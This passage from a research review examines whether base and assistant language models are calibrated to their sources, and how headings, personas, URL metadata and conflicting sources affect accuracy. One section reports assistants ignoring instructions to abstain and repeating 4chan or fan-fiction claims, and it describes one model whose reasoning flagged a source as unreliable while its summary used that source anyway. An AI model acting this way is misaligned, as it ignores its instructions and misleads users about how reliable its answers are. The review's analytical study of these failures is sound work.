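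So Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration inside a question-and-answer frame with a competent implied author. They recognise part of this limit, since their theory requires the questions and the prompt to be reasonably typical of the training text. They therefore expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about popular misconceptions, but they did not test it.

The best-known earlier result has a similar limit. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a question, possible answers labelled (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the word "Answer:". The largest models' probabilities for these labels were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests. When the researchers added worked examples, they drew them at random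 from the same test as the question.

Kadavath and colleagues often found good calibration without any examples in the prompt, and five examples improved it further. But even without examples, a lettered list of options followed by "Answer:" looks like an exam, and in an exam with an answer key, the correct letter is expected to come next. Calibration also depended on the exact format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" substantially reduced both accuracy and calibration, and calibration was worse in the default format of one large test collection, which did not use lettered options.

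Lin and colleagues found that larger GPT-3 models repeated more misconceptions when they wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA questions. With lettered options, Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration and no decline with size. One explanation is that the exam format implies an author who knows the answers, whereas a bare question does not. Another is that the list of options simplifies the task, since the model no longer has to divide its probability among many wordings. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, and it also involves different models.

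Kadavath and colleagues also had models write an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. Adding worked examples improved the calibration of these estimates more than it improved the model's ability to separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones. We would expect this if the examples mainly show the model how often proposed answers on this kind of page are true.

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023) is also often cited on calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues cite it alongside Kadavath and colleagues' paper when discussing multiple-choice questions. A multiple-choice test also stays within a question-and-answer frame, with or without worked examples.

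### When the text states the chances

Some texts specify what the probabilities should be. If a bag contains 17 red and 99 blue marbles and Billy draws one without looking, the chance of red is 17 in 116. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models continue such passages with matching probabilities. Its test passages are descriptions of marbles and other coloured objects, short word problems, and sentences about drawing a whole number at random from a range.

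The models did poorly. In one example with 98 blue and 99 red marbles, GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%. On the colour passages and word problems, a fixed rule that puts 70% on the more numerous option came closer to the stated chances than any of the tested models.

Most of the main results, however, concern post-trained models, and the results for base models are harder to interpret. On the colour passages, the eight base models put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours. The rest went to other continuations, which may have been reasonable, but the error measure counts it as error. With 51 purple and 98 white marbles, a model that put 40% of its probability on the two colours, in exactly the right proportion, would have an error of about 0.44. The base models' average errors on colour passages were between 0.47 and 0.60, so much of their apparent miscalibration may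 come from the probability they put on other continuations.

The number ranges are a fairer test, because there the base models put 82% to 96% of their probability on valid numbers. They were not far from the stated chances, with errors of 0.13 to 0.21, compared with 0.38 for always choosing the same position in the range and 0.22 to 0.71 for the post-trained versions of the same models. On average, they gave the most likely number a probability of 28%, when the ideal was 23%. Lovering and colleagues attribute part of the base models' advantage to low probability on all the options, but that is hard to reconcile with the 82% to 96% they put on valid numbers here.

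Lovering and colleagues also found that in colour passages and word problems, base models had larger errors when one of the two numbers was much more common than the other in a large text corpus. Word frequency may affect the models' probabilities. But small numbers tend to be more common in text, so a pair such as 3 and 950 differs greatly in both frequency and size. A model that always stayed close to even odds would do badly on such pairs even if frequency had no effect.

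Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a model's probabilities should match the chances stated in the text. But writers don't pick the colour of a fictional marble at random. A storyteller who mentions a single white marble among 99 black ones may well have the hero draw the white one. A model that predicted this would be calibrated to the text even though its probabilities differed from the stated chances. To tell whether base models fail at predicting text, we would need to know how often real passages of this kind end with each colour.

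Later work suggests that training on suitable text can produce the missing behaviour. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on requests for a random number from a named distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and spread. After training on 24 families of distributions, the models' error on 12 other families typically fell by a factor of two to four. The models also gave more varied answers to many open-ended requests, such as naming a random city, but most of the models got worse at grade-school mathematics.

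One of their two methods drew numbers from the right distribution and trained the model to predict them with the usual log loss. It worked about as well as a method that gave the model the full target probabilities at every token. Log loss can therefore teach a model to follow stated probabilities when the continuations in its training text follow them. This fits the idea that ordinary corpora mostly lack such text, but it is only indirect evidence about pretraining. All 12 models were already post-trained, so the fine-tuning may have partly reversed an effect of post-training.

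### How to test calibration by source

None of these experiments measures whether a base model is calibrated separately for an encyclopedia, a forum and a novel. Nakkiran and colleagues come closest because they report each question set separately, but their sets differ in subject and difficulty, and the implied author always answers correctly. Kadavath and colleagues also compare tests and formats rather than writers. Good calibration on several question sets makes calibration by source more plausible but doesn't establish it.

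Researchers could test this directly by taking pages from several sources that were not in the model's training data, cutting each page just before a checkable claim, and recording the probability the model gives to each version of the claim. They would need to compare these probabilities with what the page went on to assert, to test calibration to the text, and with which version is true, to test calibration to the facts. On the careless quiz site, a probability of 0.5 for the correct answer is perfectly calibrated to the text but too low for the facts, because that answer is always true.

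Real pages from different sources also cover different subjects, so the test should compare the same claims across sources wherever possible. A second version could keep the passage fixed and change only its heading or the name of the site. This would isolate the effect of the source cue, but an artificial combination of heading and passage may have no real frequency to compare the forecast with. Both versions should hold constant the number of worked examples, the share that are correct, the answer options and the method for grouping answers by meaning. A separate experiment could vary the share of correct examples to test whether the model's confidence follows the reliability of the page.

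The results should include a separate calibration curve for each source, the number of questions used to compute it, and how much probability the model gave to answers that the researchers did not score. With 100 independent questions from one source, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 5 percentage points. This sample is large enough to detect the 20-point errors in the two-site example, but not a 3-point error.

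Researchers should also measure how easily a reader or a trained classifier can identify the source from the prompt alone. If the best clue in the prompt identifies the source correctly 80% of the time, as with the page layouts, even an ideal predictor will be 13 points off on each site. A model with the same error may already be using all the information the prompt contains about its source.

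## Does an expert source in the prompt make answers more accurate?

If a base model answers wrongly because the text so far implies a careless writer, attributing the text to an expert should help. The main causes of stomach ulcers are a bacterium and common painkillers, but many people still blame stress. Suppose a modern medical reference would continue the sentence "Most stomach ulcers are caused by" with "bacteria" 80% of the time and "stress" 10% of the time, while forum posts would continue it with "bacteria" 30% of the time and "stress" 60%. The table shows an ideal predictor's predictions with and without a medical heading, again with invented weights.

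| | Weight of reference | Weight of forum | "bacteria" | "stress" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heading | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Medical heading | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The heading changes the most likely continuation from the false answer to the true one, although the model has learned nothing new. The model already associated "bacteria" with medical writing, and the heading made that kind of writing more likely.

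This also limits the gain. An average cannot exceed its largest component, so no heading can raise the probability of "bacteria" above 0.80. If the model never learned the answer to another question, and every source gives that answer a probability of 0.05, changing the weights on the sources leaves it at 0.05. There is a partial exception when the expert writes out the working, because the intermediate steps can lead the model to an answer it could not have given immediately.

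The heading also leads the model to reproduce the expert's errors and gaps. A heading from a 1970 medical textbook would make "stress" a more likely answer, because many doctors then blamed it. An encyclopedia is a poor source on why a particular printer jams, while a forum for its owners may explain it correctly.

### Professor Smith and the conspiracy theorist

An early test of such cues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions to elicit false answers that some people believe. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is truthful. Because a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by declining every question, they also judged whether each answer was informative.

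The default prompt consisted of six short questions with sensible answers, including "I have no comment" for the square root of banana. The "helpful" prompt began by explaining that a Professor Smith had been told to research each answer carefully, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Questions and answers from the default prompt followed, including the one about the banana. The "harmful" prompt instead showed three questions answered by a conspiracy theorist. Lin and colleagues also tried the question alone, a chat between two strangers and a blog post. The results for the largest GPT-3 were:

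| Prompt | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default questions and answers | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| Question alone | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| Chat between strangers | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
| Professor Smith ("helpful") | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Conspiracy theorist ("harmful") | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

The Professor Smith prompt raised truthfulness by 38 percentage points over the default prompt, although about 34 of those points came from true but uninformative answers, mostly ones like "no comment". The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only 3 points, which could be due to chance with 817 questions. The human Lin and colleagues tested gave true and informative answers 87% of the time.

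The Professor Smith prompt still did better than random refusals would have. With the default prompt, 19% of GPT-3's informative answers were true. If GPT-3 had then declined questions at random until only 63% of its answers were informative, about 12% of all its answers would have been both true and informative. With the professor prompt, 21% were. So the prompt made GPT-3 decline mainly where it would have been wrong, or corrected some of its answers, or both. It is unclear how much of this was due to the professor, because the prompt also contained explicit instructions and permission to decline. With the chat between strangers, which involved no expert, 31% of informative answers were true, compared with 34% with Professor Smith.

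The comparison with the default prompt also exaggerates the gain. Lin and colleagues included 437 of the 817 questions because the largest GPT-3, given that same prompt, did not consistently answer them correctly. On the other 380, the Professor Smith prompt raised the average truth score (which allows for partly true answers) from 0.28 to 0.60, compared with 0.21 to 0.59 on the full set.

Individual answers show that the expert cue can improve accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. When asked which conditions aspartame causes, GPT-3 answering as the conspiracy theorist listed cancer, diabetes, autism and brain tumors, while as Professor Smith it described a sugar substitute with no known health problems. When asked how long LSD can stay in the spinal fluid, it answered "up to a year" as the conspiracy theorist and "up to two weeks" as the professor. Both answers are false, though the professor's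 is more believable.

### Does a larger model make better use of the cue?

With the default prompt, truthfulness fell from 37% for the smallest GPT-3 to 20% for the largest. But the smallest model often gave uninformative answers, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 14% to 18%. The largest model also scored slightly better than the second largest on the 380 questions that Lin and colleagues had not tested on GPT-3.

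GPT-Neo/J, a family of similar models that was not used to select the questions, provides better evidence that larger models repeat more misconceptions. Its truthfulness fell from 44% to 27% as model size increased, and it also fell on the 380 untested questions. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models in every family did better. For example, the largest GPT-3 answered that broomsticks can be used for flying, but when asked about mops instead, it answered that they can be used to clean floors.

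Larger models do not always do worse. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Gopher models improved at the largest sizes, up to 280 billion parameters. Their developers had filtered the training text more heavily for scientific sources. Lin and colleagues expected prompts that ask for truthfulness to help larger models more, but they compared prompts only on the largest GPT-3 model.

Code provides a clearer result on size. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. They gave it 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved problems. The solutions to those three were either correct or contained a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step too early. Automatic tests then checked Codex's code.

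Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained buggy solutions than when it contained correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Larger models are probably better at detecting subtle bugs, and a bug can only affect a model's estimate of the programmer's skill if the model detects it.

Chen and colleagues also inserted a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs. This helped only a little, and the quality of the earlier code mattered more in this experiment. Including three correct solutions in the prompt led to better code than including none, although they may also have helped by showing the expected format.

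One objection is that bugs confuse the model because they are unusual, but Chen and colleagues think this is unlikely to be a large factor, since public code contains plenty of them. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones after buggy solutions, though the gain from size was smaller than after correct solutions.

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) later reported a much larger drop. Models had to finish a half-written function. They succeeded on the first attempt between 41% and 55% of the time when the half-written code was sound, and between 0.5% and 3.1% of the time when it contained a potential bug. This is weaker evidence about an implied author, because the bug was in the function the model had to complete. To pass, the model had to detect the bug and write around it, which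 is harder than writing a new function below someone else's bad one.

### Naming the source during training

Developers usually discard most information about where a training page came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) instead put each document's web domain, such as wikipedia.org, above its text for the first 90% of training. They calculated the loss only on the document, so the model learned to use the domain but not to predict it. For the last 10%, they removed the domains so that the model would also work without them.

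A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained in this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, with five worked examples per question and no address in the prompt. A model trained normally on the same amount of text averaged 55.7%, and it needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

Gao and colleagues then tested what happens when an address precedes the question. They gave the model trained with addresses no worked examples. This table shows its accuracy on two sets of school science questions (ARC), a set of commonsense questions and a set of elementary science questions (OpenBookQA).

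| Address in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

The most striking result is the gain of about 6 points on commonsense questions. The paper's introduction attributes a gain of this size to the address of an invented site, Fact Quiz Master, but in the detailed results it came with the address of Fact Monster, which Gao and colleagues describe as a real site. When they tested invented addresses separately, with five worked examples in each prompt, the average score over the ten tests rose from 56.7% to 57.2% for the model trained with addresses, and from 55.7% to 55.8% for the normally trained one.

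The worked examples may explain why the second gain is so small. The address of a trivia site implies that the page contains questions and answers, and that the answers are right. Five correct examples already imply both, which leaves little for an address to add. However, the two tests used different addresses, which could also account for part of the difference between the gains.

When Gao and colleagues had the normally trained model write freely after Wikipedia's address, its text was less toxic than without the address, although the effect was stronger in the model trained with addresses. A source cue can therefore change how a base model writes even where similar cues barely change its accuracy.

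To find out why addresses help in training, Gao and colleagues replaced each site's address with a meaningless random string shared by all documents from that site. The resulting model also averaged 56.7%. Keeping only the ending of each address, such as "org", reduced the average to 56.2%. They conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping documents, either because the model learns which groups are most useful or because it forms a more orderly representation of the corpus.

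This conclusion applies to training, since those averages come from prompts without an address. Steering a model with an invented address is different because the model has never seen the address and can only respond to the meaning of words in it, such as "fact" and "quiz". Random strings have no such meaning.

### Which labels help?

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared three kinds of label in models with 1.5 billion parameters: the full web address, a score from 0 to 5 for educational quality, and a pair of categories for topic and format. Only the addresses sped up training. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8% on nine tests, against 46.7% for a model trained normally. Without worked examples, the averages were 46.9% and 46.7%.

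This fits an earlier finding by Higuchi and colleagues, which Fan and colleagues summarise. In experiments on artificial data, labels in training helped only if the later prompt was long enough to reveal what kind of text it was, and could do harm when the prompt was short, possibly because a model that is usually given the source gets less training in inferring it from a few words.

Fan and colleagues also put suitable labels in the prompts. A matching address raised the average from 47.8% to 48.3%, about the same gain as Gao and colleagues found with five examples. In the model trained with categories, matching categories raised the average from 46.7% to 47.5%, so a label can help steer a model even if it doesn't speed up training.

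The quality score is the most direct test of whether it helps to tell a model which writers are good. Asking for the highest score raised the average from 46.6% to 47.0%, hardly better than the 46.7% from normal training. But the pages in the corpus had already been selected for educational value, so they probably differed little in quality.

Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of the earlier training method on their own data, where it averaged 46.7%, the same as normal training. They also found no benefit from training with topic labels, whereas Gao and colleagues found that topic labels worked almost as well as addresses, possibly because the two sets of labels differed in detail. Gao and colleagues had a language model write a short phrase for each document, such as "technology leader biography", while Fan and colleagues sorted all documents into 576 combinations of topic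 and format.

### Why expert personas can lower accuracy

People often begin prompts to chat assistants with an instruction such as "You are a mathematician." Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested such personas on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In their main comparison, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a persona of about five tokens and 66.3% with a detailed one of about 150 tokens.

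The "base model" in Hu and colleagues' comparison is the same instruction-tuned assistant without a persona, run with its default system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation), so the result is not about base models in the sense used here. For individual models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they also report results with an empty system prompt and the average over all 12 personas, most of which are irrelevant to the question. The last two rows show models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

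| Model | Default | Empty system prompt | Matched persona | Average of 12 personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 71.3% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | (no default prompt) | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 64.0% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 51.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 51.5% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The matched persona lowered accuracy in all five models, but by about as much as a typical persona did, so the loss has little to do with expertise. Some of the low scores may also reflect a problem with the format. With the matched persona, Llama scored 21.8% on social sciences, whereas a model that had merely lost access to its knowledge should score about 25% by guessing among the four options. That subject area also had no real expert persona and used a "helpful assistant" persona instead. In the results by model, Qwen's accuracy fell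 only in the two areas that used this substitute and was unchanged with the science and humanities personas. Hu and colleagues nevertheless write that accuracy fell in all four areas.

An expert persona may fail to improve accuracy because an assistant model is already set up to answer questions. Each MMLU prompt also contained five worked examples, which already made a competent author likely. This would explain why the persona does not help, but not why it lowers accuracy.

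Another explanation is that a persona instruction is not a source cue. Mathematicians' papers don't begin with "You are a mathematician", so in the training text the phrase is poor evidence that a mathematician wrote what follows. Post-training then teaches the model to treat such instructions as requests for a certain manner. In a separate test, where another model graded written answers out of 10, expert personas raised scores for science by 0.60 and lowered those for coding by 0.65. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain in science to a more structured format, not additional knowledge. These differences are uncertain because each category had only ten questions.

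The length of a prompt could also lower accuracy. In the main comparison, the five-token persona accounted for 3.6 of the 5.3 points lost, so length explains at most about a third of the loss. Length may matter more by weakening the cue itself. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) reports that, in base models, a trait placed inside a full personal profile had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. This effect is a change in the model's answers, not in their accuracy, but a source named once in a long prompt might lose influence in the same way.

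Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona activates instruction-following, which interferes with recall, and that models trained more heavily to obey system prompts therefore lose more accuracy. Mistral, which has no default system prompt, lost 1 point, while Llama lost 22. But among the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the one built on Llama lost less than 3 points and the one built on Qwen lost 18, whereas among the ordinary assistants Llama lost more than Qwen.

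Earlier results on personas are also mixed. Hu and colleagues cite work that found better reasoning with role-play prompts and a study by Zheng and colleagues (2024) that found no reliable benefit across 162 roles. These results don't rule out a benefit from a real source cue in a base model. To test that, researchers would have to give a base model and its assistant version the same questions, once below a textbook heading and once below a persona instruction.

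### What happens to confidence?

None of these experiments on expert sources and personas measured calibration. Hu and colleagues came closest, because they computed the model's probability for each lettered option, but they reported only how often the most likely option was correct.

Calibration has to be measured separately because an expert's confident style can hide the model's uncertainty. Suppose a biography needs a birth year that the model never properly learned. A biographer would know the year and state it without hedging. The model can't tell which year the biographer would write, so if it is well calibrated, it might give its best guess a probability of 30% and spread the rest over nearby years. Guesses like this will be wrong about 70% of the time, but the text will still state them without hedging, so the uncertainty is visible only in the probabilities.

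Studies of other prompt changes give little reason to expect an expert cue to improve calibration. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that most prompt changes did not consistently improve calibration. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) gave models different personalities and had them judge the relevance of documents. Most were overconfident, but the personalities did not include levels of expertise.

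Even if a prompt improves calibration, it may not help the user tell which answers are wrong. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and always reports 90% confidence. A prompt that makes it always report 60% corrects its calibration on average, but every answer still has the same confidence. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested models on judging whether one variable causes another. Asking one model to reason step by step brought its stated confidence closer to its accuracy on three datasets, but did not consistently make it better at separating its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

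## Does each source get the weight its reliability warrants?

A heading is evidence about who is writing. But writers often report other people's claims, which may conflict. To predict which claim the writer will go on to treat as true, a model has to estimate how reliable each source is.

By Bayes' rule, the weight a source's claim deserves depends on how much more often the source would make it if it were true than if it were false. If the source would make the claim equally often either way, the claim should not change the model's estimate of whether it is true. A model can go wrong by misjudging which sources are more reliable, or by ranking them correctly but giving each one too much or too little weight.

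### Learning from training which source to follow

Next-token training somewhat encourages a model to learn which sources to rely on, because an accurate source helps it predict other documents. A mountain's height in a good atlas will also appear on thousands of other pages, while a made-up figure will mostly appear in copies of its source.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model learns how reliable a source is. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 base model on text about 60 invented chatbots. Two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot. The training text also included unsourced descriptions of 40 of the chatbots, each agreeing with one of the two sources. TechNews's reliability was the share of these that agreed with it. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots do.

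| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Answers that match TechNews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

So the model learned to follow the source that the rest of the text supported. The slight lean towards TechNews in the last row could be chance, or GPT-3 may already have associated a technology title with knowledge of chatbots.

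The table doesn't show whether each source got the right weight. When TechNews is right 75% of the time, the model should give its description a probability of 75%. But if models always output their most likely answer, one that gave it 75% and one that gave it 99% would both name it nearly every time. The table also covers only whether the model could recall the right description. When Berglund and colleagues required the model to act as the chatbot described by the more reliable source, the early results were inconclusive.

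Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used random strings as sources to remove the associations that come with a name. They mainly used the base model Pythia-2.8B. In the first stage of fine-tuning, the text contained definitions, each made up of a source tag, an alias and the name of a famous person, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Separate documents asked and answered questions about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with those answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did. The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases. A third had the reliable tag, a third had the unreliable tag, and a third had a tag the model had not seen before, as a baseline.

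Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. The training loss was almost identical for both sets of definitions, so the difference did not arise because the model had learned one set less well as text. The model could predict what either source would write, but it drew more on the reliable one when answering questions.

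The strength of the effect depended on how often the tag was right. A tag that was right only half the time had no effect. When tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied on them too heavily. It used the trusted tag's few false definitions more than the distrusted tag's few true ones, even though the training questions showed which definitions were true.

Nobody has fully explained this effect. A probe on the model's activations could not recover which tag had introduced an alias, so the weighting seems to happen when the model learns the definition, and the model probably doesn't look up the source when it answers. Oddly, the effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, and in one test the model used definitions with a completely new tag more than those with the reliable tag.

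Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the effect in three other model families, and in Pythia models it became noticeable at about a billion parameters. They also cite a related finding by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) that putting a fixed string in front of useful documents helped a model answer questions about them. But these early experiments used artificial data in which every statement has a label and each source is equally reliable on every topic. Most pretraining text has no such labels, and many real sources are reliable on some subjects but not others.

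### When nothing marks the wrong answers

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) examines what a model learns when right and wrong answers look alike and no source distinguishes them. Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched these frequencies would give right and wrong solutions equal probability.

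The usual test for a preference for truth compares the probability a model gives to the correct solution with the probability it gives to one wrong solution. This overstates the preference. Suppose half the solutions to a problem are correct and the rest each contain one of 12 equally common errors, and the model cannot predict which error will occur. If it matches these frequencies, it gives 50% to the correct solution and about 4.2% to each wrong one. The correct solution then has 92% of the pair's combined probability, even though the model has no preference for truth, because the other 50% is divided among 12 errors and the test counts only one of them.

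Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of every error that the generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(each possible error))

Frequency matching gives a share of exactly 50%, however many errors are possible. With random errors, the results for the model with 86 million parameters were:

| Measure | Result | Excess over 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the correct solution against all possible errors | 59.0% | 9.0 points |
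| Share against only the error in the corpus | 77.6% | 27.6 points |
| Pairs in which the correct solution scored higher | 87.4% | 37.4 points |

The comparisons with a single error exaggerate the effect by a factor of three to four. This exaggeration misled Krestnikov in an earlier version of the paper. When each problem's error came from either of two false rules instead of always from the same one, the correct solution won 79% of comparisons instead of 47%, and Krestnikov took this as evidence of a preference. But the share hardly moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim in the new version.

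That leaves a preference of 9 points. A model perfectly calibrated to this corpus would score 50%, so the model that scored 59% is slightly miscalibrated to the text, in the direction of the facts. The preference persisted when wrong solutions outnumbered right ones. With four random errors for every correct solution, frequency matching would give the correct one 20%, but it got 36%.

The preference for correct solutions disappeared when the errors followed a coherent false rule, such as the same mistake applied to every equation. The model then preferred the correct solution in 43.5% to 48.8% of comparisons at every model size Krestnikov tried in the main experiment. The figure was below 50% mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution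 in 72% of comparisons, and when the rule supplied 80%, the model did so in 90%. These comparisons are fair because a single rule gives only one wrong solution per problem. Krestnikov also found no preference for truth in Wikipedia paragraphs when a substitution was consistent, such as changing every "France" to "Japan".

In a further experiment, Krestnikov tried to separate the effect of coherence from that of the number of possible errors. He trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and scored them all against the same kind of list of about 17 possible errors per problem. Only the method of choosing the error in the training corpus varied. When the choice was random, the correct solution's share was about 5 points above the neutral 50%. When the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error, so the model could learn to predict it, the share fell to about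 7 points below 50%. When two or three digits determined the error, which is harder to learn, the share was close to 50%.

The 474-million-parameter model still gave the correct solution 65% of the probability when the only alternative was the error used in the corpus. The correct solution's share fell below 50% because other possible errors also received some of the probability. These results therefore don't establish that the models came to assign more probability to the predictable error than to the correct solution. A predictable error may have drawn probability towards the false system, or it may have reduced the model's confidence in the correct arithmetic. Krestnikov's saved data don't show which happened.

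This single-author preprint studies small models, mostly on artificial mathematics. On the main corpus, models with fewer than 86 million parameters showed no preference for truth, partly because the measure reads too low for small models. On a second corpus, the preference appeared in models with 12 million parameters or more. In one unexplained exception, models favoured the truth, with a share of 55.6%, over a single false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution.

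If the pattern holds for ordinary text, typing errors and random slips should do little lasting damage, while popular misconceptions should do much more. People who think that sugar makes children hyperactive all make the same claim, so their error resembles a coherent rule more than noise. The model would then need clues about who is writing to tell the misconception from the truth, and the truthful persona that Joshi and colleagues propose would be one way to use those clues.

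### Which named sources do assistants prefer?

The experiments above all used base models or small networks trained only to predict text. The research on conflicting sources named in a prompt mainly concerns assistants.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables that described the same invented person, building or organisation but disagreed on one detail, such as nationality. The researchers attributed the tables to different invented sources and measured how the probability of each answer changed. Because the subjects and sources were invented, the models could not rely on prior knowledge of either.

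Every model preferred a table with a source to one without. In the combined results for all 13 models, government agencies ranked first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

This default ranking seems sensible, but repetition overturned it. When a social media user's table appeared twice, all the models switched from the government's version to the user's. Attributing the two copies to different users had about the same effect. But when a single copy was attributed to both users, the models kept to the government's version.

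The average effect of a repeated table from one user was 30 percentage points, while that of a second supporter in a single table was about 6. Bayes' rule would require something close to the opposite. If two users make a claim independently, and each one's word favours it by 2 to 1, together they favour it by 4 to 1, even if the claim is printed only once. If one user repeats it, the evidence stays at 2 to 1. A next-token predictor may have learned to favour repeated claims from ordinary documents, where a statement that has appeared twice is likely to appear again. Schuster and colleagues did not test that explanation, but they showed that further training could remove most of the repetition effect in one small model.

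Because the facts were invented, we can't use the experiment to judge whether the preferences were the right size. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) compared a vision-language model's ranking of eight news outlets with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that assesses the accuracy of news organisations. They showed the model, which takes images as well as text, screenshots of identical news articles under different mastheads and asked whether the source was credible. The correlation between its ranking and the site's ratings was 0.88. The model ranked *The New York Times* first and the *National Enquirer* last.

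With only eight outlets, the true correlation could be much lower. The model rated the *Daily Mail* as credible, although the site gives it a low rating, and placed it above the *Daily Mirror*, which the site rates higher. When an article showed signs of poor sourcing but appeared under a respected outlet's name, the model still tended to call the source credible.

### A doubtful source with no rival

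Ranking two sources is easier than deciding how far to trust one. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) compared the two tasks. They generated documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 4chan and a fan fiction site. Each document had a web address to match its source. They instructed assistants to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say "I don't know" if they had no reliable information.

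In the first test, only an untrustworthy document contained the answer, so the assistant should have declined to answer. In the second, a reliable document gave a slightly different answer, which the assistant should have chosen. The table gives failure rates for two models, with *Britannica* as the reliable source.

| Untrustworthy source | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no rival | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with rival | o4-mini, no rival | o4-mini, with rival |
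|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | 37% | 3% | 96% | 1% |
| Fan fiction | 71% | 7% | 97% | 2% |
| Unattributed, conspiratorial text | 47% | 3% | 100% | 3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the first test. The other four models that Ahdritz and Kleiman report in detail failed at least 90% of the time. So an assistant could almost always choose *Britannica* over 4chan and still apply no minimum standard of reliability, repeating what 4chan said when there was nothing to compare it with.

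A doubtful source can still supply the best available guess. If the only figure for an agency's budget comes from a short story, that figure may well be more likely to be right than any other single number, but a model is still wrong to give it without reservation after being told to abstain. Ahdritz and Kleiman scored answers, not probabilities, so a model might have repeated the figure while assigning it a low probability.

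However, a third test suggests a further problem, because all the models could identify the better sources when asked but did not consistently act on that judgement. The assistant had to write a factual summary from one reliable and one unreliable document. In one case, Gemini's written reasoning included a warning that fan fiction is creative writing and needs caution, but the finished summary still named a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

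Ahdritz and Kleiman suspect that pretraining without web addresses is partly responsible, because models then have to tell sources apart mainly by style. The researchers suggest adding the addresses as a possible remedy. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and those that reasoned before answering generally did better, so newer assistants may fail less often.

### What is a stated reliability worth?

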